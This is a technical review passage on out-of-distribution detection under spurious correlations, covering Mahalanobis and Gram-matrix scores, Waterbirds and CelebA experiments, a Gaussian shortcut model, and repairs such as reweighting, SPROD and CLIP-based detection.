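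$$s_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance gives less weight to directions that vary a lot within the classes. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the score in the first and 4 in the second.

Lee and colleagues prefer features to softmax probabilities because an image far from all the training data can also be far from the decision boundary, which gives it a high softmax probability. Their full method also slightly changes the pixels and combines distances from several layers, and these additions account for much of its success. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data, FPR95 was 67.5% for MSP, 13.5% for ODIN, 45.5% for the distance at the last layer alone and 3.6% for the full method. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*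 (2020) found that a version of the distance that ignores the classes works about as well, which suggests that the score does not depend on how confident the classifier is.

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, compare something closer to texture. Each layer $l$ of the network produces a set of maps that show where in the image each feature is active. With these maps as the rows of a matrix $F_l$, the Gram matrix is

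$$G_l = F_l F_l^\top.$$

An entry of the Gram matrix is large if two features are active in the same places. Each entry sums over all positions, so the matrix records which features occur together but not where, which is why researchers often use Gram matrices to describe an image's style. To emphasise strong activations, Sastry and Oore also compute $G_l^p = (F_l^p F_l^{p\top})^{1/p}$ for $p$ up to 10, taking the powers entry by entry.

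They record the minimum $m$ and maximum $M$ of every entry over the training images of each class. When a new image arrives, the classifier predicts its class, and each entry $v$ contributes

$$\delta(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m \le v \le M \\ (m - v)/|m| & \text{if } v < m \\ (v - M)/|M| & \text{if } v > M. \end{cases}$$

If an entry ranged from 2 to 5 in training, a value of 6 contributes 0.2. The contributions at layer $l$ add up to $\delta_l(x)$, and the anomaly score is

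$$s_{\text{Gram}}(x) = \sum_l \frac{\delta_l(x)}{\mathbb{E}[\delta_l]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\delta_l]$ is the layer's average total on held-out normal images. The method requires no OOD images for tuning.

### A lake that looks more normal than a duck

Suppose a bird classifier uses two features. The core feature $c$ is 1 for a waterbird's body, −1 for a landbird's and 0 if there is no bird. The background feature $b$ is 1 for water and −1 for land. The log odds of "waterbird" are $2c + 4b$, and an MSP detector accepts an image if the classifier's largest class probability is at least 0.95 (an anomaly score of at most 0.05).

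| Image | $c$ | $b$ | Log odds | Largest probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.998 | accepted |
| Empty lake | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.98 | accepted |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0.88 | flagged |

The detector misses the anomaly, the lake, and raises a false alarm on a real bird, the waterbird on land. No threshold can correct both errors, because any threshold that accepts the waterbird also accepts the lake.

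This classifier also mislabels the waterbird on land, so a test on such birds would reveal the problem. But a classifier can label every bird correctly and still treat an empty lake as more normal than a waterbird on land. With log odds of $5c + 3b$, for example, the waterbird on land has log odds of 2 and gets the right label, but the empty lake has log odds of 3. The lake has higher log odds whenever the background has more than half the weight of the bird.

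### Three levels of correlation

Sagawa and colleagues created Waterbirds in 2019 by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from the Places database. In the training set, 95% of the birds are on the matching background. According to *SAGE* (2026), only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

Ming and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds with different correlations $r$, where $r$ is both the share of waterbirds on water and the share of landbirds on land. At $r = 0.5$ the background carries no information about the class. At each level, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 four times and computed the energy score. Their spurious OOD set consists of land and water scenes from Places. Although they illustrate the idea with a boat on a lake, they chose the test images as backgrounds, not for any particular object in them. The other OOD images come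 from SVHN and two scene collections, LSUN and iSUN. The table gives the mean FPR95 in percent and its standard deviation over the four runs.

| OOD images | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious (land and water) | 59.9 ± 12.4 | 74.2 ± 13.1 | 74.4 ± 12.5 |
| iSUN | 19.7 ± 10.7 | 43.2 ± 12.5 | 57.4 ± 15.5 |
| LSUN | 22.6 ± 12.1 | 43.3 ± 16.7 | 52.7 ± 13.7 |
| SVHN | 15.3 ± 5.1 | 25.5 ± 8.1 | 43.9 ± 23.8 |

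Spurious OOD images are much harder to detect than other OOD images. At $r = 0.7$, the detector accepted 74.2% of them as in-distribution, compared with an average of 37.4% for the other three sets.

The evidence that stronger correlation makes spurious images harder to detect is weaker. FPR95 rose by 14.5 points between $r = 0.5$ and $r = 0.9$, but with four runs per level and standard deviations above 12, the standard error of that difference is about 8.8 points. The rise is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. It is much clearer for iSUN and LSUN, at 4.0 and 3.3 standard errors, and is 2.3 for SVHN. The same classifiers produced all three of these results, so they are not independent confirmations.

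Oddly, the clearest effect is on images with neither birds nor the training backgrounds. The normal images may explain this. Between $r = 0.5$ and $r = 0.7$, FPR95 on iSUN more than doubled while AUROC barely changed (from 91.9% to 91.8%), and LSUN and SVHN show a similar pattern. We would expect this if a small group of normal images had become much harder to recognise, because FPR95 depends on the most unusual 5% of them. The most likely group is birds on the wrong background. As with the waterbird on land in the example, accepting them would require a threshold that also lets in many other images. Scores for each combination of bird and background would settle the matter, but Ming and colleagues do not report them.

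The 59.9% at $r = 0.5$ also needs explaining. If the two kinds of bird are equally common, a classifier that weighs the evidence correctly should give an empty lake a probability $r$ of being a waterbird, which is 50% at $r = 0.5$ and 90% at $r = 0.9$. At $r = 0.5$, the lake should be easy to tell from any clearly visible bird. Most of the missed anomalies therefore don't depend on a correlation in the Waterbirds training set. A likelier cause is that the training set has no pictures without birds, so training never penalises a confident prediction on such a picture.

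Ming and colleagues also found that, on average, the classifier labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. This shows that the background influences the label, but not how strongly. In a picture without a bird, a small weight on the background can decide the label because there is little other evidence. For example, if the log odds of a waterbird were $5c + 0.1b$, the classifier would label every empty lake as a waterbird, but with a probability of only 52%.

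### Bald men and coloured digits

The second experiment used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The classifier had to tell grey hair from other hair. In the training set, 82.9% of the people with grey hair were men, and 82.9% of the others were women. The spurious OOD images showed bald men. FPR95 was 71.3% on these images, compared with an average of 13.9% on SVHN, LSUN and iSUN. The standard deviation for the bald men was only 4.1 points, so this gap is well established. Lowering the correlation from about 0.8 to 0.7 only reduced FPR95 to 70.2%.

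The classifier labelled 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired, which Ming and colleagues attribute to gender. Age could also be a reason, because bald men are older on average than men with hair, and a classifier that had learned to associate wrinkles with grey hair would give them the same label.

The third dataset, ColorMNIST, gives the best evidence that correlation itself matters. The classifier learned to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart on backgrounds of four colours, with two colours paired with each digit. At $r = 0.25$ every colour was equally likely for both digits, and at $r = 0.45$ each digit appeared on its own two colours 90% of the time. The spurious OOD images showed other digits on the same four colours.

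| ColorMNIST, FPR95 | $r = 0.25$ | $r = 0.35$ | $r = 0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious OOD images | 5.4 ± 1.8 | 13.5 ± 1.9 | 30.5 ± 10.4 |

The first increase alone, from 5.4% to 13.5%, is about six standard errors. These test images also fit the definition of a spurious OOD input better than the Places scenes do, since each shows an unknown object on a familiar background. Classification accuracy stayed above 99.9% at all three levels, so it did not reveal the problem. The images are far simpler than photographs.

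### Five scores on the same three tasks

Ming and colleagues then compared all five scores at high correlations of 0.45 for ColorMNIST, 0.7 for Waterbirds and about 0.8 for CelebA. The table gives FPR95 in percent for the spurious OOD images, with the average for the other OOD sets in brackets.

| Score | ColorMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.0 (3.2) | 74.7 (47.5) | 83.7 (22.6) |
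| ODIN | 38.1 (1.9) | 77.3 (34.1) | 81.1 (11.5) |
| Energy | 30.5 (7.7) | 74.2 (37.4) | 71.3 (13.9) |
| Mahalanobis | 15.0 (0.0) | 69.4 (0.8) | 78.8 (2.3) |
| Gram | 4.3 (0.1) | 58.3 (0.7) | 81.2 (3.1) |

On Waterbirds, the two feature-based scores miss less than 1% of the ordinary OOD images, compared with 47.5% for MSP. Image quality may be part of the reason. SVHN images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and Liang and colleagues used LSUN and iSUN images shrunk to the same size. If Ming and colleagues enlarged similar versions to match the bird pictures, the resulting blur would make them easy to detect, especially with a score based on texture.

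No score was best at detecting spurious images on all three datasets. Ming and colleagues write that the Mahalanobis score brings the largest improvement, but in their results the Gram score did better on ColorMNIST and Waterbirds. The Gram results appear in the preprint but not in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2022. On CelebA, energy did best and the Gram score was almost as poor as MSP, with an AUROC of 68.6%. The five-point advantage of Mahalanobis over energy on Waterbirds is also small compared with energy's standard deviation of 13 points between runs, and the comparison gives no standard deviations for the other scores.

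Dilution, the problem with irrelevant columns in tables, might explain why the Mahalanobis score detects house numbers so much better than empty lakes. A house number probably looks unusual in many of the 512 features, while an empty lake looks unusual only in those that respond to birds. If only one feature did, and the lake deviated by 3 standard deviations in it, then by the formula from the tabular case the lake would score only $(9 - 1)/\sqrt{1024} = 0.25$ standard deviations above the average normal image. With ten such features, the gap would be 2.5 standard deviations, so this explanation works only if the network represents the bird in very few features.

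### A Gaussian model of the shortcut

To explain why spurious images are hard to detect, Ming and colleagues analyse a simple model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, with probability $\eta$ of being 1. The core features and the background features follow Gaussian distributions whose means depend on the label:

$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{\text{inv}},\ \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

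The core features behave the same way everywhere, but $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ depend on the environment $e$. For a single feature $z$ with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the evidence for $y = 1$ is

$$\log \frac{p(z \mid y = 1)}{p(z \mid y = -1)} = \frac{(z + \mu)^2 - (z - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}\, z.$$

The best classifier adds up the evidence from all features, so it uses the background whenever the background carries information about the label.

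Training in several environments might seem to solve this, because the background's relation to the label differs between them. Ming and colleagues show that a shortcut can remain. If there are no more environments than background features, and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, then there is a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length 1 such that

$$\frac{\mathbf{p}^\top \mu_e}{\sigma_e^2} = \beta$$

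has the same positive value in every environment. Take two background features, waves and reeds, each with variance 1. Suppose photographs of waterbirds average 3 for waves and 1 for reeds on coasts, but 1 and 3 in marshes, and that landbirds have the corresponding negative averages. Each feature is a better clue in one environment than in the other, but their sum averages 4 in both. A training method that looks for features with a stable relation to the label has no reason to prefer the beak to this sum.

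Training may even favor the sum, because the background direction alone can give fewer errors than the core features. With equally common classes, this happens when $\beta\sigma_e > \lVert \mu_{\text{inv}} \rVert / \sigma_{\text{inv}}$, that is, when the background direction separates the classes by more standard deviations. If the class means lie 2 standard deviations from the midpoint in the background direction and 1.5 in the core features, the error rate is 2.3% using the background and 6.7% using the core features.

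Theorem 1 applies this to an OOD input. A classifier that uses the core features and the shortcut has log odds of

$$\frac{2\,\mu_{\text{inv}}^\top z_{\text{inv}}}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2} + 2\beta\, \mathbf{p}^\top z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}.$$

If the input's core features have no component along $\mu_{\text{inv}}$, the first term is zero and only the background and the class frequencies remain. To produce any chosen probability $q$ for $y = 1$, the background must have the value

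$$\mathbf{p}^\top z_e = \frac{1}{2\beta} \log \frac{q\,(1 - \eta)}{\eta\,(1 - q)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and equally common classes, a probability of 99% requires a value of $\tfrac12 \log 99 \approx 2.30$. An input with no bird in it can therefore get as high a probability as any input with a real bird.

The theorem proves that such inputs exist, but how common they are depends on the strength of the shortcut. If $\sigma_e = 1$, the backgrounds of waterbirds have a mean of $\beta$ in this direction and a standard deviation of 1. With $\beta = 1$, about 10% of them exceed the required value of 2.30. With $\beta = 2$, the required value drops to 1.15 and about 80% of them exceed it, so most ordinary water scenes would get a probability above 99% even with no bird in them.

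The theorem is also about class probabilities, so it does not show that feature-based scores must fail. An input with core features of zero lies $\lVert \mu_{\text{inv}} \rVert / \sigma_{\text{inv}}$ standard deviations from both class averages in the core direction. A Mahalanobis score can detect such an input if the classes are well separated in that direction and other features don't obscure the difference.

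### Pasted birds and untouched scenes

Every normal image in Waterbirds is a composite of a bird from one photograph and a background from another, while the spurious OOD images are unedited photographs. The two sets therefore differ in cut-out edges and mismatched lighting as well as in the presence of a bird. Ming and colleagues do not discuss this difference. *SpurLens* (2025) raises the related concern that multimodal language models may make mistakes on Waterbirds because its images are synthetic, but this concern is about recognising birds, not detecting anomalies.

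The mismatch could make the spurious images easier to detect, since they lack the pasting marks that all the normal images share. Waterbirds and landbirds both have these marks, so a classifier has little reason to use them to tell the two apart, and the output-based scores may be largely unaffected. Gram matrices from early layers could capture the marks as texture. That would fit the Gram score's lead on Waterbirds and its poor result on CelebA, which has no pasted images. However, the Gram score also did best on ColorMNIST, where normal and OOD images are made the same way, so it can have an advantage without pasting marks. Later detectors, such as those in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) and *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), use the same kind of test set, so the same question applies to their results.

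A cleaner test would paste boats, dogs and other objects onto the same scenes as the birds, using the same method. Researchers have already built similar images for other purposes. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) provides 1,137 ImageNet scenes with the original object removed and filled in, along with cut-out objects from 918 classes and controls for the marks that pasting leaves. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) replaces the background behind each Waterbirds bird without changing the bird's own pixels. Comparing anomaly scores before and after the background changes would directly measure its effect. Comparing a pasted boat with a pasted duck on the same lake would show whether the detector responds to the object.

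## Repairing classifier-based detection, and the argument that it cannot be repaired

The Waterbirds experiments point to two faults in the classifier. It relies on the background to predict the label, and it has never trained on pictures without birds. Most repairs address the first fault. The extra information they need ranges from a background label for every training image to just the names of the classes. Li and colleagues argue that no such repair can work in general.

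### Training for invariance across environments

If we know the background of every training picture, we can treat water and land as two environments and train the classifier to work the same way in both. Ming and colleagues tested five such methods. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to learn features for which the same final layer is optimal in every environment. Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in loss between environments, and group distributionally robust optimisation (GDRO) minimises the loss of the worst group. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) is meant to learn features from which a second network cannot predict the environment, and its conditional version (CDANN) does the same within each class. The table gives results in percent for spurious OOD images, using the energy score.

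| Training method | Waterbirds AUROC | Waterbirds FPR95 | CelebA AUROC | CelebA FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.0 | 74.2 | 82.0 | 71.3 |
| IRM | 81.3 | 72.4 | 82.7 | 70.1 |
| REx | 81.3 | 73.8 | 81.9 | 72.4 |
| GDRO | 82.9 | 70.8 | 83.4 | 68.8 |
| DANN | 81.1 | 72.8 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| CDANN | 82.1 | 72.4 | 82.9 | 69.9 |

GDRO produces the largest gain on Waterbirds, 2.0 points of AUROC. With four runs per method, the standard error of that difference is about 3.2 points, so the true effect could be zero or several points.

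Ming and colleagues take these results as support for their theorem that a classifier can still rely on the background after training in several environments. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Ranganath (2023) offer a simpler explanation, that the environments were badly chosen. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and 70% of each are on the matching background. A classifier that uses only the background can give every water picture a 70% chance of showing a waterbird, and every land picture a 70% chance of showing a landbird. It is then right 70% of the time in both environments and has the same loss in each, so REx does not penalise it. It also satisfies IRM, because 70% is the correct probability in the only environment that contains water.

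GDRO could help if its groups combined bird and background, as Ming and colleagues describe. But Zhang and Ranganath point out that the software used in the experiments requires every class to appear in each environment, so the groups are defined by background alone. Giving more weight to the water pictures then makes them count more in training but doesn't change the share of them that show waterbirds. DANN, by contrast, trains features to reveal nothing about the background, but the kind of bird helps predict the background, so those features have to lose some information about the bird.

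These methods need environments in which the link between bird and background differs. For example, 90% of the waterbirds in one photographer's pictures might be on water, and 60% in another's.

### Reweighting and the independence penalty

Zhang and Ranganath use the same background labels to remove the correlation directly. If $y$ is the bird label and $z$ the background, each training picture gets the weight

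$$w(y, z) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}.$$

In a set of 1,000 pictures with equally common classes and 90% of birds on the matching background, the 450 waterbirds on water get a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ each, and the 50 waterbirds on land get $0.5/0.1 = 5$. Each group then counts as 250 pictures, as does each of the two groups of landbirds. Background and label are no longer correlated in the weighted data, so relying on the background doesn't reduce the weighted loss. The drawback is that 50 pictures have to represent every waterbird on land.

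At a correlation of 0.7, reweighting raised the AUROC of the energy score on Waterbirds from 82.1% to 86.9%. Zhang and Ranganath call the gain statistically significant, but it is about 2.1 standard errors over four runs, and an ordinary two-sided t-test would require 2.4. Reweighting also helped with other output-based scores, on CelebA and on coloured digits, except for the energy score on the digits. These results are more persuasive. Zhang and Ranganath also regenerated Waterbirds with different random seeds. The AUROC of the unrepaired classifier varied drastically between versions, but reweighting still helped. Because of this variation, small differences in AUROC between studies that each generated their own Waterbirds mean little.

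Reweighting imitates a training set with no correlation. Ming and colleagues trained a classifier on such a set, and its AUROC on spurious images was 88.5%. The reweighted classifier is already close to that, and we should not expect it to improve much more, because it still has no training pictures without birds.

Scores based on internal features need a further step. After reweighting, Zhang and Ranganath could still predict the background from the Waterbirds features with an AUROC of 92%, the same as before. The classifier had less reason to use the background for the label, but the background still contributed to distances between features. They therefore add a penalty to the reweighted loss:

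$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda\, I\big(z;\ \phi(x), y\big).$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much information the features $\phi(x)$ and the label together contain about the background. A second network estimates $I$ by predicting the background from them. The calculation uses the reweighted data, in which the bird doesn't help predict the background, so the penalty doesn't force the network to discard information about the bird.

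The penalty needs to include the label because features can be independent of the background overall and still mix it with the bird. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, the bird feature $y$ and background $z$ of normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the network computes $y + z$, subtracting 1 if the sum exceeds 1. We can't infer anything about $z$ from this number alone. But the network outputs 0.3 for both a normal input with $y = 0.6$ and $z = 0.7$ and an anomaly with $y = -0.4$ on the same background. The joint penalty rules this out because we can work out $z$ from the number once we know $y$.

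With the penalty, the AUROC for predicting the background fell from 92% to 74%, so the features were still not independent of it. Mahalanobis detection of spurious images generally improved, except on the coloured digits and, because of high variance between runs, on the more strongly correlated version of CelebA. The penalty can make other scores worse. At a correlation of 0.9 on Waterbirds, it raised the Mahalanobis AUROC for house numbers from 99.0% to 100%, but lowered the AUROC of MSP from 91.5% to 69.8%. An engineer therefore has to choose the score before training the network. Training also takes a lot of computation, because the second network has to be updated after every step of the first.

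Background labels are not always necessary. On Waterbirds, Zhang and Ranganath obtained comparable results by using the outer border of each picture in place of its background label. A classifier given only the border estimates $p(y \mid z)$. Someone still has to suspect that the background is a spurious feature and know where in the picture to find it, and the border contains no information about a watermark in the middle.

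### Splitting classes into groups without background labels

SPROD, the method in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, needs only the class labels. It assumes that a training image is misclassified because it shares spurious features with the wrong class, and it uses these mistakes to find the groups. The anomaly score is an image's distance to the nearest prototype, which is the average of a group's features.

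Take four waterbirds and four landbirds, each with a bird feature and a background feature. The waterbirds are at $(1, 4)$, $(1, 3)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(1, -3)$, where a positive second value means water. The landbirds are their mirror images, at $(-1, -4)$, $(-1, -3)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, 3)$. (SPROD first scales all feature vectors to length 1, which we skip here.)

1. The first stage averages each class, which puts the waterbird prototype at $(1, 0.75)$ and the landbird prototype at $(-1, -0.75)$.
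2. The second stage classifies the training images by their nearest prototype. The waterbird at $(1, -3)$ is 3.75 from its own prototype and 3.01 from the other, so it comes out as a landbird. The three correctly classified waterbirds get a new prototype at $(1, 2)$, and the misclassified one gets its own at $(1, -3)$.
3. The third stage assigns every waterbird to the nearer of the two waterbird prototypes and averages again. The bird at $(1, -1)$ is 3 from the first and 2 from the second, so it joins the bird at $(1, -3)$. The final waterbird prototypes are $(1, 3.5)$ and $(1, -2)$, one for water and one for land.

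The landbirds split in the same way. A boat on a lake, at $(0, 3)$, has a first value that fits neither kind of bird.

| Image | Score after stage 1 | Score after stage 2 | Score after stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird $(1, 4)$ | 3.25 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Waterbird $(1, 3)$ | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Waterbird $(1, -1)$ | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Waterbird $(1, -3)$ | 3.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Boat $(0, 3)$ | 2.46 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

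After the first stage, the boat looks more normal than half of the birds, because the prototypes lie between the two backgrounds and ordinary birds are far from them. At the end, the boat scores higher than every bird. The second stage alone would not have been enough, because the misplaced bird at $(1, -1)$ pulls the water prototype away from the birds on water.

SPROD depends on the initial prototypes making mistakes that reveal groups within a class. If the prototypes classify every training image correctly, SPROD doesn't split any class. If they misclassify an image because the bird is blurred or mislabelled, SPROD still treats the image as evidence of a group.

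### Five benchmarks and a frozen network

The researchers compared SPROD with eleven post-hoc detectors on Waterbirds, CelebA and three other datasets. UrbanCars pastes cars and accompanying objects onto city or country scenes, so the scene and the object are both spuriously correlated with the class. Animals MetaCoCo has photographs of 26 kinds of animal on eight kinds of background, with two kinds held out as anomalies. The anomalies in Spurious ImageNet contain only a spurious feature, such as a bird feeder without a bird. The table gives AUROC in percent for SPROD and four of the other detectors.

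| Detector | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62.3 | 46.0 | 38.5 | 79.7 | 83.1 | 61.9 |
| Energy | 62.0 | 45.4 | 38.4 | 79.9 | 80.6 | 61.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 90.2 | 57.8 | 91.8 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 72.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.6 | 54.5 | 91.1 | 79.7 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| SPROD | 98.8 | 61.6 | 97.4 | 82.1 | 85.3 | 85.0 |

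SPROD has the highest AUROC on every dataset. It leads the best rival on each by 2.0 points on average, but by 0.2 points or less on three of them. Its main advantage is that it does well on all the datasets, which matters to a user who cannot know in advance which detector suits the next anomaly. Even so, its average FPR95 is 49.1%, so it misses about half of the anomalies when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs.

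CelebA remains unsolved. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the anomalies are again bald men. SPROD's FPR95 is 93.7%, close to the 95% that random scores would give. The choice of classes may partly explain this, since a bald man does belong in the class of people who are not blond.

Most of the difference between the 98.8% for Waterbirds and the 79% to 87% that Ming and colleagues reported in 2021 probably comes from the network. Ming and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the biased bird pictures, whereas SPROD's experiments used a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet photographs and left it unchanged. With this frozen network, plain nearest neighbours already reach 98.6%. The network's size doesn't explain the difference, because SPROD still scores 98.3% with a frozen ResNet-18.

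In a direct test of fine-tuning, training the network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for feature-based scores. A network trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object has features that distinguish a bird from a lake, but fine-tuning it on two kinds of bird does nothing to preserve them.

Marks left by pasting could also give frozen features an advantage, because a frozen network may detect cut-out edges that a fine-tuned one learns to ignore. SPROD is nearly perfect only on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the two datasets whose normal images are composites. This is weak evidence, since the other three datasets are harder for other reasons too, and some UrbanCars anomalies also contain a pasted object.

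To test the choice of score, the researchers kept SPROD's prototypes but passed the distances through a softmax. Performance fell substantially, most on the datasets with two classes. As Lee and colleagues pointed out, softmax probabilities can be high for images far from all the training data. For example, an image at distances of 10 and 13 from two prototypes gets a 95% probability for the nearer one, while a bird at distances of 1 and 2 gets 73%.

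### Detection from class names alone

Vision-language models make it possible to skip the biased training set altogether. CLIP, the best known, learned from captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Maximum concept matching (MCM), which *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* introduced, encodes the name of each known class as a vector $t_k$ and compares it with the image's vector $v$:

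$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x) = 1 - \max_k \frac{e^{\cos(v,\, t_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v,\, t_j)/T}}.$$

This is MSP with similarities to class names in place of logits. Later methods add more text, such as class descriptions generated by a language model or neutral phrases that compete with the class names.

On Waterbirds, these methods do about as well as SPROD. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists published AUROCs of 98.4% for MCM and 99.0% for CMA, the best text-based method. SPROD also gets 99.0% when it uses CLIP's image features. (The main text gives CMA 98.6% and says SPROD outperforms it, but the appendix shows the tie.) These differences are much smaller than the differences among reported results for MCM. Two later papers that reran MCM on Waterbirds with the same version of CLIP reported AUROCs of 93.3% and 90.3%, and its FPR95 ranges from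 5.9% to 25.7% across the three reports.

A detector that never trains on the Waterbirds dataset cannot learn a bias from it. But CLIP's own training images presumably show ducks on ponds too, so it may still rely on spurious correlations, even though these results mean that its features separate birds from landscapes well. The approach also requires classes that a short phrase can describe, so it suits waterbirds better than a particular model of circuit board.

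### Features that a classifier has no reason to learn

All of these repairs assume that the network's features contain the information needed to recognise the anomaly. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on the known classes often lacks that information. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, reaching 95% test accuracy, and then used dogs as the anomalies. Fur, ears and legs are enough to tell a cat from a truck, but dogs have them too, so the network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, hardly better than chance.

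Choosing a different score would not solve the problem in this example. If dogs and cats have the same distribution of features, any post-hoc score has the same distribution for both. Background labels would not help either, because there is no background shortcut to remove.

To measure how common this is, Li and colleagues used four networks trained on ImageNet and gave a linear classifier an unfair advantage by training it on the features of both normal and OOD images. They then tested this "oracle" on new images from the same two sources. On the harder OOD sets, even the oracle could not fully separate the OOD images from the normal ones. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method.

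A linear oracle's error, however, is only an estimate, not a lower bound, because a nonlinear method can do better with the same features. Suppose one feature is 1 for waterbirds, −1 for landbirds and 0 for empty lakes. No single cut separates the lakes from both kinds of bird, so a linear oracle would do no better than chance, but the distance to the nearest class average would separate them perfectly. With hundreds of features, a linear classifier has many more ways to separate the lakes from the birds, so the measured error is still informative.

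Detection can also fail when the features contain the right information, because the useful dimensions are lost among many others. Li and colleagues pooled the features of normal and OOD images, found the main directions in which they vary, and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number gave the best result. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to these directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers (ViTs), this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

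The 32 directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes, made the same detector worse on textures and on plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection. Methods that choose directions from normal data alone gave little or no improvement on the transformers. A user who doesn't know what the next anomaly will look like therefore has no reliable way to pick the directions.

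Output-based scores have a further problem, because they measure uncertainty about which known class an image belongs to. A photograph of a desk with a laptop and a mug can fit several ImageNet classes, so the classifier is rightly uncertain even though the image is normal. When Li and colleagues used only such multi-label images as the normal data, the AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD was about 60%. Classifiers can also be too confident about anomalous images, and their predictions for pictures of striped textures were so confident that detection was close to chance.

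### Outliers, ensembles and larger models

Outlier exposure supplies the missing pictures by adding example anomalies to the training data and training the classifier to assign them equal probability across the known classes. Li and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, using a large set of other photographs as the outliers. Detection improved on most test sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs. Accuracy also fell by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced pictures of the known classes, presumably because the classifier had learned to give uncertain predictions for anything unfamiliar.

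Adding a class for outliers has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

These experiments show that outliers help when they resemble the anomalies that appear later. With spurious features, we often know something about what those anomalies will look like, because the troublesome inputs share the training backgrounds. A method called KIRBY makes such outliers from the training images. It erases the regions that the classifier relies on to identify the class and fills them in to match the surroundings, which turns a duck on a lake into something close to an empty lake. This supplies the pictures without birds that the training set lacks. But if the classifier relies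 on the water, KIRBY may erase the water and leave the duck.

Another proposal is to train an ensemble of networks and treat an input as suspicious if their predictions differ. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects uncertainty about which model is right, which shrinks as the training set grows, although the number of possible anomalies stays the same. When they estimated this uncertainty for the last layer of a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse with more training data and approached the performance of a single model.

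The argument shows that an ensemble can fail to detect anomalies, since members that all rely on the water would still agree about the lake. It doesn't show that an ensemble must get worse as data accumulate. The experiment covers only a last layer on fixed features, where enough data determine the prediction for every input. Whole networks have more freedom, so two that agree on every bird can still disagree about a boat.

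Larger models and broader pretraining help much more. The table gives FPR95 in percent for MSP with a small ImageNet classifier and with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the largest model Li and colleagues tested. DINOv2 learned its features from an internet-scale collection of images.

| OOD images | ResNet-18 | DINOv2 ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 83.2 | 56.2 |
| Textures | 71.0 | 48.0 |
| iNaturalist | 73.9 | 44.8 |

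Li and colleagues emphasise the errors that remain even with the largest model, where the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5% and the best detector did clearly worse than the oracle. They also found that AUROC rose sharply for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but ImageNet-OOD was drawn from that larger collection, so those models had already trained on pictures of the supposedly unknown classes.

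### How far the objection reaches

The objection is strongest for a network trained from scratch on a few classes, such as the one that could not tell dogs from cats. SPROD's results fit it well, since fine-tuning on two kinds of bird made detection worse. They also show a way around it, which is to use a frozen network whose features were learned outside the biased dataset. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, but argue that it does not change what the scores measure. The result therefore depends on whether the pretraining happened to cover the differences that matter. It probably did for birds and lakes, but is less likely to have done so for a hairline crack in an unfamiliar machine part.

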